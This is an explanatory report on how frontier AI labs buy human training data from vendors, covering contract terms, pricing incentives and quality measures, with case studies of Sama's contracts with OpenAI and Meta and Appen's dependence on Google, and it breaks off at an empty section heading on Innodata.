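# How AI data vendors are paid, measured and chosen by frontier labs

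## What labs buy and how a data contract works

AI data vendors recruit and pay people to write, label or judge material, and supply that material to AI developers. Their customers include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general models. Better-known vendors include Scale AI, Surge AI, Appen, Sama, Invisible and Mercor.

A lab that buys human judgment cannot see how much care went into it. The lab pays for something it can count, such as items, hours or a finished dataset, and inspects a sample. The terms of the purchase therefore determine how much a vendor gains from careful work, as opposed to work that is fast or merely looks right.

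### How human work enters a model

The people who produce the data are called raters, and they are usually contractors. The simplest thing they produce is a label, which assigns an item to a category such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers use labels to train filters and to sort other data. Written answers take longer. The rater writes a prompt and a good reply, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the reply, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team set aside millions of third-party examples, got better results from a smaller set supplied by its own vendors, and stopped collecting after 27,540 examples.

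Preference data record which of two or more model answers a rater judged better. For Llama 2, a rater wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, picked one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a numerical score. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to prompt x, and let c and r mark the chosen and rejected replies. Training then lowers the quantity

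−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises above the other's. Meta then trained the chat model towards replies with high scores. The formula has no term for whether the rater read both replies, so a careless choice moves the scores just as a considered one does.

Newer purchases often centre on tasks and graders. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, by which a person or a model grades an answer. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace or program with tasks and an automatic grader. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment startups for a newsletter of the research group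 Epoch AI. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis by Kourabi and Patel (2026), reports that professionals such as doctors and lawyers often design the tasks, write the expected solutions and help write the rubrics. A bad rubric does more harm than a single bad comparison because it misgrades every attempt at its task.

Labs hire raters through vendors. The details are rarely public, but the chipmaker NVIDIA has described the arrangement for some of the preference data it publishes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Scale AI found and managed the raters for general, science and coding questions, and the firm Translated did so for other languages. The work involved more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. For the preceding dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Scale AI set raters' pay by project, skill and the local cost of living. Many raters know the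 vendor by another name, since Scale AI has recruited through Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge AI through DataAnnotation.

### A purchase from shortlist to renewal

The fullest public account by a buyer is in Nathan Lambert's textbook on training with preference data, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An earlier version, *Futures of the data foundry business model*, appeared in his newsletter, Interconnects, and draws on his experience buying such data at the AI company Hugging Face.

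A lab starts by shortlisting vendors, but vendors also choose their customers. They can organise only a limited number of raters at once, so they favour customers with large budgets and influential names, and a new customer may have to wait. They also discount the first batches, in Lambert's words, "to get training teams hooked". A vendor's published client list is poor evidence of experience, because Lambert reports that some vendors have listed companies they never worked for. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys environments from more than a dozen suppliers, partly to push prices down, and that OpenAI spends more with fewer suppliers.

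The lab then pays for a pilot, a small order with agreed measures of success. Digital Divide Data, itself a vendor, advises buyers to treat the pilot as the real evaluation, and Careerflow's *Who Leads the Human Data Market?*, a marketing page, suggests running it for two to four weeks. The advice is sensible, but a vendor has a strong incentive to put its best raters on the pilot and ordinary ones on the contract that follows.

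A careful buyer compares rival vendors by giving them the same task and instructions. Meta's Llama 2 team found that different vendors and platforms could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". The most direct comparison is to train a model on each vendor's sample, but this is slow and expensive. It also reveals little about any individual rater. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's performance reflects the mixed work of many people and is known only late.

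The two sides then sign a general contract, usually called a master services agreement, which settles ownership, liability, payment terms and termination. Two vendors' standard forms are public: Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a template on a UK government purchasing site, and Sama's *Master Service Agreement*. Sama's customer owns the finished work once it has paid, while Appen's customer receives only a licence unless the order provides otherwise. Even where the customer owns the work, Appen keeps a right to use it to improve its own services. Lambert warns that the fine print may bar open developers from publishing the data they bought.

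The statement of work sets one project's task, volume, price, deadline and acceptance test. Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, under which an AI developer hires annotators directly, gives a typical list of contents: objectives, deliverables, quality standards, deadlines and pay. The statement of work may also contain service-level targets, which are measurable promises about accuracy, speed or volume. Digital Divide Data recommends fixing the protocol for measuring accuracy as well as the target. This is sound advice, because "95% accurate" means little until both sides know who checks the work and against what. Buyer and vendor also agree on instructions for the raters, which are often long and cover many corner cases. The buyer must book raters with scarce skills, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

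Vendors then deliver the data in weekly batches, because a reward model learns to judge the kind of reply it has seen, and the chat model's replies change as it improves. Meta therefore gathered fresh comparisons on the newest version of Llama 2 before each new round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds, with feedback to the raters along the way. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks to calibrate the instructions, and expects to throw away more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. On a first attempt at Hugging Face, it did not, and the team had to keep collecting comparisons of replies from models it no longer trusted. Lambert thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on data that is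 never used to train a final model.

Each batch needs an acceptance decision, and the standard forms favour the vendor. Appen's template gives the customer five business days to ask for revisions, and treats silence or productive use of the data as acceptance. Under Sama's terms, work counts as accepted on delivery unless the statement of work sets a procedure. Both firms also promise work that meets general industry standards, and will redo or refund work that falls short if the customer complains within 90 days (Appen) or 30 days (Sama). However, data can meet those standards and still teach the model nothing. Scale AI's older terms for its on-demand service disclaimed any control over the quality of the output. Appen's five-day window looks short against Lambert's timetable, in which a buyer learns whether the data help in the fourth or fifth week, long after the first batches have been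 accepted.

A well-staffed lab does not rely on such clauses. For Llama 2, Meta had reviewers approve each annotation, fix small faults, or reject it with written feedback. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that this review seems to have covered only the written answers, not the far more numerous comparisons. Lambert says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver as contracted until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

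Finally, the lab renews or leaves. Both templates let a customer terminate only for cause, such as a serious breach that the vendor fails to fix within 30 days, but a lab can usually leave by declining to sign the next statement of work. When Google was preparing to leave Scale AI in June 2025, two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* expected the exit to be quick because of how such contracts work. The risk of losing a lab this way probably gives a vendor with few customers more reason to maintain quality than any warranty does.

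### Ways of charging

Vendors charge in several ways, which differ in who bears the cost of slow or faulty work. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, but the parties can negotiate different terms.

| Charge | What the lab pays for | Who bears slow work | Who bears rejected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | Each accepted item | The vendor, or the rater if the vendor also pays by the item | The vendor, which redoes it unpaid and may dock the rater |
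| Hourly rate | Hours worked | The lab | The lab, unless the contract excludes hours of rework |
| Cost plus a margin | The vendor's costs and an agreed percentage or fee | The lab | The lab, unless the contract disallows the cost |
| Fixed-price dataset | A finished collection | The vendor | The vendor before acceptance, the lab afterwards |
| Volume commitment | A minimum quantity over a period, at one of the other rates | The vendor, if it promised a pace | Depends on the underlying rate |

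Unit prices vary enormously with the difficulty of the task. In Interconnects, Lambert reproduced an anonymised Scale AI price quote in which simple instructions were fairly cheap and a scientific report was extremely expensive, but he could not tell whether a "unit" meant a whole conversation or a single reply. By 2025, one expert annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters. Some products have a fixed price. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a working copy of a website, on which a model practises clicking and typing, at about $20,000. The lab pays once and reuses the copy for later models.

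Under a cost-plus-percentage contract, the vendor earns more when the work costs more. A volume commitment carries a different risk for the lab, which may change its mind after agreeing to buy. The Hugging Face team had this kind of trouble in its last weeks, when it had already booked raters but had no good model for them to rate.

### The vendor's profit on one item

Under a unit price, the vendor's profit on an accepted item is

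profit = price − (rater pay per hour × hours per item) − checking cost − expected rework

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab pays $30 per accepted comparison. The vendor pays raters $20 an hour, each comparison takes 45 minutes, and checking it costs $4. The lab rejects 10% of comparisons, and the vendor spends another $19 on labour and checking to fix each one, after which it passes. Rework adds an average of $1.90 per comparison, so the profit is 30 − 15 − 4 − 1.90 = $9.10, about 30% of the price.

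If the raters hurry and finish in 30 minutes, and the rejection rate doubles to 20%, labour falls to $10 and expected rework rises to $2.80. Profit still climbs to $13.20. Rejections would have to exceed about 49% before hurrying became less profitable than the original pace, or about 34% if second attempts failed as often as first ones. At the original pace, halving the checking cost to $2 by checking less also raises profit, unless rejections rise above about 23%.

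An hourly rate reverses the incentive, giving the vendor no reason to rush or to be efficient. If the vendor bills $30 an hour and pays workers $20, it earns $7.50 on the slow comparison and $5.00 on the quick one, before the cost of checking.

When a lab pays per unit, the vendor's pay depends on the rejection rate, which counts only the faults the lab catches. A fault the lab misses costs the vendor nothing unless the lab later notices that its model has not improved, traces the problem to that vendor, and places its next order elsewhere.

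### How buyers measure quality

A golden question is a test item with a known answer, mixed into ordinary work to check whether a rater is taking care. Golden questions quickly catch raters who always guess, but are poor at catching those who guess occasionally. For example, a rater who gets 95% of golden questions right when careful and 50% when guessing could guess on a third of all items and still score 80% (these figures are also invented). In preference work, the "known" answer may be only the buyer's taste. In one of its entry tests for Llama 2 raters, Meta compared candidates' preferences with those of its own team and required a match on more than 26 of 31 questions.

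Rater agreement, or how often raters give the same answer to the same item, can be measured without an answer key. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used three to five raters per item and excluded an item from reward-model training if even its three closest scores were more than two points apart. The reasoning was that such a task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Developers commonly treat disagreement as noise around one stable preference, an assumption that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes and questions.

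Agreement between raters separates careful raters from careless ones only when the choice is easy, as a simple model from Liu and colleagues shows. In the model, a careful rater answers as a random member of the population would, and a careless one flips a coin. Two coin-flippers agree 50% of the time on any pair of replies. Two careful raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) on a pair that splits people 60 to 40, and about 90% of the time on a pair that splits people 95 to 5. Meta saw a related pattern in Llama 2, whose safety reward model matched raters' choices on 94% of the safety-test pairs where they had marked one reply "significantly better", but on only 55% of the closest pairs. A vendor whose renewal depends on high agreement does better with easy items, which are often not the ones a lab most needs help with.

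In an expert audit, a senior reviewer re-examines a sample of the work. Liu and colleagues regard this as the industry's main method but argue that it works poorly for preferences, since a careful rater may disagree with the expert. The rejection rate is the share of delivered items that the buyer sends back. A low rate can mean good data or a hurried inspection by the buyer. Handling time is the time a rater spends on an item. Very short times suggest guessing, while long ones may reflect care, difficulty or, where the vendor bills by the hour, padding.

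### What is public, and how far to trust it

Most of these dealings are confidential. Sama's standard terms treat the agreement's own terms as confidential. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) is public, but any separate agreement that a customer has signed offline overrides it, so it may not describe any lab's actual deal. Developers disclose little more. *Decoding Alignment* could not establish whether Meta's published cleaning steps for Llama 3 applied to the preference data for its reward model. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

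The surviving evidence varies in quality. Securities filings by listed vendors such as Appen and Innodata deserve the most trust, because auditors check the accounts and misstatements carry penalties. Signed contracts and authenticated leaked documents are precise, but each shows only one deal at one moment. Buyers' own papers and named first-hand accounts like Lambert's explain procedure well but include little about price. Company statements are attributable, but the company is usually selling something. Press reports based on unnamed sources come next, and are stronger when several people confirm the same figure. Outside estimates are less reliable, and vendors' marketing is the least reliable.

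An estimate can seem more authoritative once an academic paper repeats it. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, puts the cost of Llama 2's preference data at $8 million, which would be about $5.60 per comparison, but its source is Lambert's newsletter, not Meta. A vendor's total revenue can also be uncertain. Reuters' unnamed sources put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

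## Sama: hourly contracts with OpenAI and Meta

Sama's dealings with labs are unusually well documented because journalists obtained its internal papers and former workers sued it. The company is based in San Francisco and employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for customers such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began as a non-profit, Samasource, and marketed itself as an ethical supplier. The hourly price OpenAI paid Sama and the take-home wage of the raters who did the work are both public.

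### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

In 2021 OpenAI wanted labelled examples to train a filter that could recognise descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. From November that year it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some of them extremely graphic. OpenAI built the filter into ChatGPT to screen the chatbot's replies, and also used this work to help remove toxic material from training data.

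*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is the main account. It is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four unnamed Sama employees. According to the documents, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. About three dozen workers worked in three teams, one for each kind of text.

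Most of them were agents, the most junior grade. Three employees said an agent earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), a monthly bonus of about $70 for the explicit material, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Perrigo puts an agent's pay at no less than $1.32 an hour after tax, rising to $1.44 for those who exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could reach $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52. A Sama spokesperson gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top.

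The contract price was therefore about 9.5 times the lowest-paid agent's take-home pay and 6.3 times the best-paid analyst's. On Sama's own figures, the ratio ranges from 8.6 down to 3.3.

These ratios overstate Sama's profit. Take-home pay excludes tax, and the spokesperson said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the project's quality analysts and team leaders. It presumably also covered recruitment, counselling, idle time and head office costs. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the company can calculate the gross margin.

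The totals also suggest that Sama did not bill for every hour its staff worked. OpenAI put the eventual value of the contracts at about $150,000, which buys 12,000 hours at $12.50. Three dozen people on nine-hour shifts would have worked that many hours in about 37 working days, yet the work lasted from November to March. The teams may have spent part of their time on other projects, or Sama may have billed only the agents' hours and paid everyone else from the same money. Suppose, as an invented example, that one analyst on $2 an hour checked the work of four agents on $1.32. Take-home pay per billed hour would then be $1.82, and the ratio of the billed rate to take-home pay would fall from 9.5 to 6.9.

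### A daily quota on top of an hourly price

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected raters to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama's spokesperson said the number was 70. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. The table shows what each passage count implies if OpenAI paid for the whole shift.

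| Passages per shift | Whose figure | Time per passage | Cost to OpenAI per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sama | 7.7 minutes | $1.61 |
| 150 | Employees, low end | 3.6 minutes | $0.75 |
| 250 | Employees, high end | 2.2 minutes | $0.45 |

Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes just to read. Sama's figure leaves time for that, but the employees' higher figure does not unless most of the passages were short. Skimming can lead to the wrong label because the right one can depend on a single part of the text. In March 2022 a rater asked OpenAI how to label an explicit story that opened with a clear sexual assault but later became ambiguous about consent, which someone who read only the opening would have missed. The document contains no reply.

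Sama was paid by the hour rather than per unit, so it did not profit directly when raters worked faster. It would earn $112.50 for a nine-hour shift whether the rater labelled 70 passages or 250. A higher quota immediately benefited OpenAI by lowering its cost per label. Sama probably set a higher quota to help win the next order, since a customer who pays by the hour is likely to judge a vendor by how much work it gets for the money.

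Because OpenAI paid by the hour, it presumably also paid for time spent on wrong labels. A buyer paying per accepted item could have refused to pay for those labels. The quota pushed raters to label more passages, and the hourly price did not reward accuracy, so Sama had to protect accuracy itself through commission and checking. The commission was small, since an agent who exceeded every target earned only 12 cents an hour more than the lowest-paid agent. Sama also kept more of its $12.50 an hour if it employed fewer checkers. It is reasonable to suspect that wrong labels harmed the filter, but Perrigo gives no error rate for the labels, so this is unconfirmed.

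The harm to the raters is better documented. All four employees said the work had left them with lasting mental scars, and that counselling was rare because of the pressure to produce. Sama's spokesperson replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lab had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit content, and let workers refuse any task without penalty.

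### The image pilot and the early end

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for OpenAI on a separate task, collecting sexual and violent images. OpenAI said labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. That is exactly 63 hours at $12.50 an hour, so Sama may have charged for this work by the hour as well. According to the billing document, some of the images were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse.

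Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Its spokesperson said the pilot agreement had not mentioned illegal content, that OpenAI had added instructions later, and that Sama ended the pilot as soon as its East African staff objected. The spokesperson also said that the employees handling the account had bypassed the proper checks, and that Sama had dismissed people and tightened its vetting of sales. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the files.

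Four Sama employees said managers gave them a different reason for ending the OpenAI work: a TIME investigation, published on 14 February, of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Both the images and the bad publicity may have contributed to the decision.

OpenAI probably lost little money, since it was paying by the hour and both companies said it never paid the full $200,000. The raters were worse off. Sama moved most of them to other work without the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of an agent's combined salary and bonus. The rest lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

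### Moderation for Meta

Sama's business with Meta was older and much larger than its business with OpenAI. According to Vota's ICTworks essay *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026), it began in 2017 with a data-labelling contract that involved about 1,500 staff. Meta hired Sama in 2019 to remove harmful posts from Facebook in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Africanews' *1,100 Kenyan workers face lay off as Meta ends contract with Sama* (2026). This later work was moderation rather than model training, but it raised the same question of whether the customer or the vendor is responsible for working conditions.

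Perrigo reports that Meta's moderation contract was worth $3.9 million but gives no hourly price, so Meta's payment cannbe compared with wages as OpenAI's can. TIME's 2022 investigation found that moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would not renew the contract, and about 200 people lost their jobs as a result.

Fear of losing Meta may already have affected how Sama treated complaints. Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise the moderators in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. In its letter, Sama told him that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to Vota's account of TIME's reporting. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

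In March 2023 a group of former moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the outsourcing company that took over the moderation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counts 43 claimants, while later news reports say about 200. Their lawyers alleged that the job cuts punished workers for organising, and that Majorel had told recruiters to avoid people from Sama. If that is true, changing vendors let Meta keep the service without the workers who had complained, but it also lost their experience. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion in compensation, and the case was still open in April 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026).

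Meta told the Associated Press that its contractors must pay above the industry standard in their markets and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. A term like this makes Sama answerable to Meta, but the moderators are not parties to the contract, and Meta has little financial reason to enforce a clause that could raise its own costs. The moderators are suing both Meta and their employer, asking the court to hold Meta directly responsible.

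In its defense, Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so whether the pay claim is true depends on which minimum Sama means. The lowest pay TIME reported for moderators, $1.50 an hour, is slightly less than the minimum wage for receptionists that Perrigo cites.

### The smart-glasses footage and the end of the contract

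When Sama gave up moderation, it said it would concentrate on computer vision, which involves labelling images and video so that models can interpret them. Its workers still saw disturbing material. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that on 27 February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published accounts from unnamed Sama workers who labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses. The workers said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) reports that some felt unable to refuse assignments, although OpenAI had believed four years earlier that Sama's workers could refuse them.

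Meta acknowledged that contractors sometimes review what users share with its AI, and said users had clearly consented. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, the UK's data protection regulator then wrote to Meta, its Kenyan counterpart opened an investigation, and Meta paused its work with Sama in March while it looked into the claims.

Meta then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama announced that it had received formal notice and that 1,108 employees in Nairobi would lose their jobs. *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (Kamau, 2026) reports that Sama had told staff the day before and that the cuts would take effect at the end of the month. Sama had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta's work supported a large share of Sama's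 Nairobi workforce, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

Sama first attributed the loss to changes in client programmes, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta told the BBC that it was leaving because Sama "don't meet our standards". Sama replied that it had consistently met Meta's operational, security and quality standards, and that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, a petitioner in the moderators' case, believes the real offence was talking to the press, and told the BBC that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not address that allegation.

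Meta did not say which standard it meant, and the contract is not public. Sama's template lets a customer terminate only for cause. If Meta signed similar terms and left over poor quality, it should have given a warning first, and Sama says it received none. But a customer of Meta's size could have negotiated a right to leave at will, or could have stopped placing orders. The newspaper reports are the most likely trigger, because Meta paused the work to investigate them and never resumed it. Whatever the reason, more than a thousand people lost their jobs within two months of the reports, which could discourage raters elsewhere from reporting problems.

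On 9 November, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported from a letter to creditors that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. This makes Meta's liability more important to the moderators, since a company in liquidation can pay claims only from whatever is left. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes another suit, in which 30 former moderators accuse both companies. A week after Perrigo's report, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, still treated the question of who is accountable as open.

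### What the ethical claim was worth

A randomised trial gives some support to Sama's claim to help poor workers. Two MIT economists, David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, studied 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. According to Vota, those given training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, while those given only training had gained nothing after two and a half years. The benefit came from access to the job, which lasted only as long as customers kept buying. People who left Sama during the study also reported higher earnings, but they left one at a time while Sama was hiring, and they were not a random sample of its staff.

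Customers do not seem to have paid much for this benefit. At a meeting in 2017, Samasource said that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years, and participants heard that clients had told researchers the social impact was "the cherry on top". After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI in 2025, Sama advertised that it was a certified B Corp and a public benefit corporation, two labels for companies that commit to social aims. But the number on its home page under the heading "Responsible by design" was a 99% first-batch acceptance rate, which measures customers' satisfaction with the data, not the treatment of raters.

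The ethical label probably gave customers' reputations some protection, but that protection disappeared when they needed it. After TIME's article in February 2022, zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary, wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and later stopped doing business with Sama. A customer that reacts this way gives a vendor more reason to prevent bad publicity than to improve the conditions behind it.

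There is little evidence that the contracts enforced the claim. The OpenAI contract terms that Perrigo reports include no wage floor, limit on exposure or right to refuse work. OpenAI's spokesperson called the safeguards the company's "previous understanding", which suggests an assurance from Sama more than a contract clause. Meta described a contractual duty on pay and support but has not shown how it checked compliance. A B Corp certifier can withdraw its label but cannot make customers pay more or vendors raise wages.

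OpenAI could have written a wage floor into the statement of work and checked workers' payslips as well as their labels. Doubling the lowest-paid agents' take-home pay would have cost another $1.32 an hour before tax, about 11% of the hourly rate it was paying Sama.

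## Appen and Innodata: dependence on one large client

Sama was private, so outsiders can only guess how much of its revenue came from Meta. Appen and Innodata are publicly traded, and their published accounts show how much each relied on a single customer. Appen is an Australian company, founded in 1996, that claims to have more than a million contractors. Innodata is listed on Nasdaq and prepares training and test data for large technology companies. Both report in US dollars.

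### Google's exit from Appen

On Saturday 20 January 2024, Google notified Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by 19 March. Appen had no prior knowledge of the decision, which Google attributed to a strategic review, according to Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). Most of that Saturday in Sydney was still Friday 19 January in California, so Google probably gave exactly 60 days' notice, which suggests a 60-day notice clause, although the contract is not public. Appen's standard template requires cause for termination and Google gave none, so Google had presumably negotiated better terms.

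Google paid Appen $82.8 million in 2023, about 30% of Appen's preliminary revenue of $273.0 million. The gross margin on this work, which Appen defined as revenue less the cost of its crowd of raters, was 26%. That left $21.5 million for all other costs. Appen already had an underlying loss of $20.4 million that year, before interest, tax, depreciation and currency effects. Losing Google would have roughly doubled that loss if nothing else had changed.

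The notice arrived just as Appen seemed to be recovering. The company had met its break-even target for November and December, when monthly revenue was about $25 million. Revenue from Google averaged $6.9 million a month.

Appen responded by cutting costs. Its *Update on cost management* (2024) announced further savings in February. The company closed its offices in Toronto and Bellevue and reviewed its spending on travel and IT, according to Mehra, a reporter at the Australian business site Capital Brief. Appen expected a $60 million cost reduction plan to make 2024 a profitable year, but it reported a statutory net loss of $20.0 million (Appen, 2025). The loss was $98.1 million smaller than the year before, when the company had also written down the value of its assets.

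The raters had less time to adjust than the company did. In *Appen faces $82.8 Million contract termination from Google*, the marketing news site PPC Land expected thousands of them to lose their jobs.

### The turn to China

Appen looked for new revenue in generative AI, and in October 2024 it sold A$50 million of new shares to institutions to help pay for the work (Appen, *Equity raising to provide flexibility to pursue generative AI related opportunities*, 2024). Part of the money was for working capital, which a vendor needs because it often has to pay raters before its customers pay.

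The new work was irregular. In August 2025, Appen (2025) told investors that it had "limited visibility" on when large language-model projects would resume. It had also reduced its investment in winning US government work because of uncertain policy there. It still expected annual revenue at the low end of a range starting at $235 million. The two divisions' figures in Quartr's *Appen (APX) H2 2025 earnings summary* add up to about $231 million.

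Appen's growth came from China, where revenue roughly tripled in two years. It rose 71% in 2024, according to Quartr's *Appen (APX) AGM 2025 summary* (2025), and another 75% in 2025, to $102.9 million. The rest of the business, excluding Google, appears to have shrunk by nearly a fifth over the same period, though this estimate is rough because Appen changed how it groups its divisions.

In August, Appen (2026) published its latest accounts, which cover the first half of 2026. Its auditor, KPMG, gave them a review, which is a lighter check than a full audit.

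| Appen | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, China division (includes Japan and Korea) | $42.2 million | $76.2 million |
| Revenue, rest of the world | $59.8 million | $43.7 million |
| Total revenue | $102.1 million | $119.9 million |
| Share from the five largest customers | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| Net loss | $19.3 million | $4.5 million |

Appen's China division now brings in 64% of revenue. Appen attributes the division's growth to generative AI projects, including work that helps Chinese technology companies expand abroad. The division made an operating profit of $12.1 million before depreciation, while Appen's operations in the rest of the world lost $4.5 million. The largest client appears to be limiting Appen's growth outside China, since revenue from its other clients there grew 65% between the first and second quarters.

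Appen has therefore replaced much of its lost business, but it is not much less dependent on a few buyers. Five customers still supply more than two thirds of its revenue. The growth has also used up cash. Appen's operations consumed $4.1 million in six months, after generating $13.2 million in the same half of 2025. Over those six months, the value of work it had completed but not yet billed rose from $17.9 million to $30.7 million, so Appen is in effect lending money to customers that are mostly far richer than it is.

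Appen forecast 2026 revenue of $270 million to $300 million, according to Quartr. To reach even the lower figure, it would need about $150 million in the second half, 25% more than in the first.

### Ratings against the clock

Appen supplied many of Google's search quality raters, who judge whether search results are relevant, helpful and accurate. By 2023 some of Appen's raters were also judging answers from Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini.

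Davey Alba reported for Bloomberg in July 2023 that raters at Appen and the consultancy Accenture worked with little training and for pay as low as $14 an hour. Bloomberg saw documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Raters were instructed to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. They did not have to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness, even though one example in the documents involved the correct dose of a blood pressure drug.

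Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, had warned the US Congress in a letter that May that the pace of the work could make Bard a dangerous product. He told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long, and that they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. Google replied that it tested its products rigorously and that raters were only one of several ways it improved them. It has also said that its suppliers, as the raters' employers, set working conditions.

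Raters who worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi, made similar complaints. Varsha Bansal reported for the Guardian in September 2025 that general raters started at $16 an hour and more specialised ones at $21. One rater's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which the rater had to read, check and grade about 500 words, and sometimes more. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, described doing dozens of tasks a day with 10 minutes for each. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that the ratings were one of many measures of how well its systems worked and did not directly affect its models.

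Bloomberg's account rests partly on documents, while the GlobalLogic limits come from raters' descriptions and may not apply to every project. Google's reply does not remove the problem, because a wrong rating that never enters training can still mislead Google about whether a new version of the model is better than the old one.

To see how a time limit affects checking, suppose an answer contains ten factual claims, one of them false. Reading the answer takes two minutes, looking up each claim takes another two, and entering a grade takes one. The rater earns $16 an hour and checks claims in random order until all ten are done or time runs out. These assumptions are invented, but the time limits are as reported.

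| Time limit | Claims the rater can check | Chance of finding the false claim | Rater's pay per answer | Pay per false claim found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 (done in 23 minutes) | 100% | $6.13 | $6.13 |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 60% | $4.00 | $6.67 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 30% | $2.67 | $8.89 |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 0% | $0.80 | None found |

Shorter time limits lower the cost of each rating but raise the cost of each error found, because the rater still spends three minutes reading and grading and has less time left for checking. A buyer that counts only ratings will therefore see a saving. To see the loss, it would have to count the errors found, which it can do only if it already knows where some of them are.

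A rater who has to grade an answer without being able to check it will judge it by its fluency, layout and confident tone, and by whether its claims sound familiar. This favours a polished false answer over a true one that is hesitant or surprising. Collecting more ratings does not correct the bias, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings but a preference shared by all the raters does not. Rater agreement may not expose the problem either, since two hurried raters who both trust the more confident answer will agree.

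There is a reasonable case for some time limit, because raters paid by the hour gain nothing by finishing early and buyers need protection against padded hours. A few minutes may be plenty for deciding whether a web page matches a simple search, but a limit designed for that task causes problems when applied to a 500-word answer about medicine. A limit that grew with the number of claims would control padding and still leave raters time to check them, but someone would have to estimate the difficulty of each task in advance.

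### Innodata's growth with one customer

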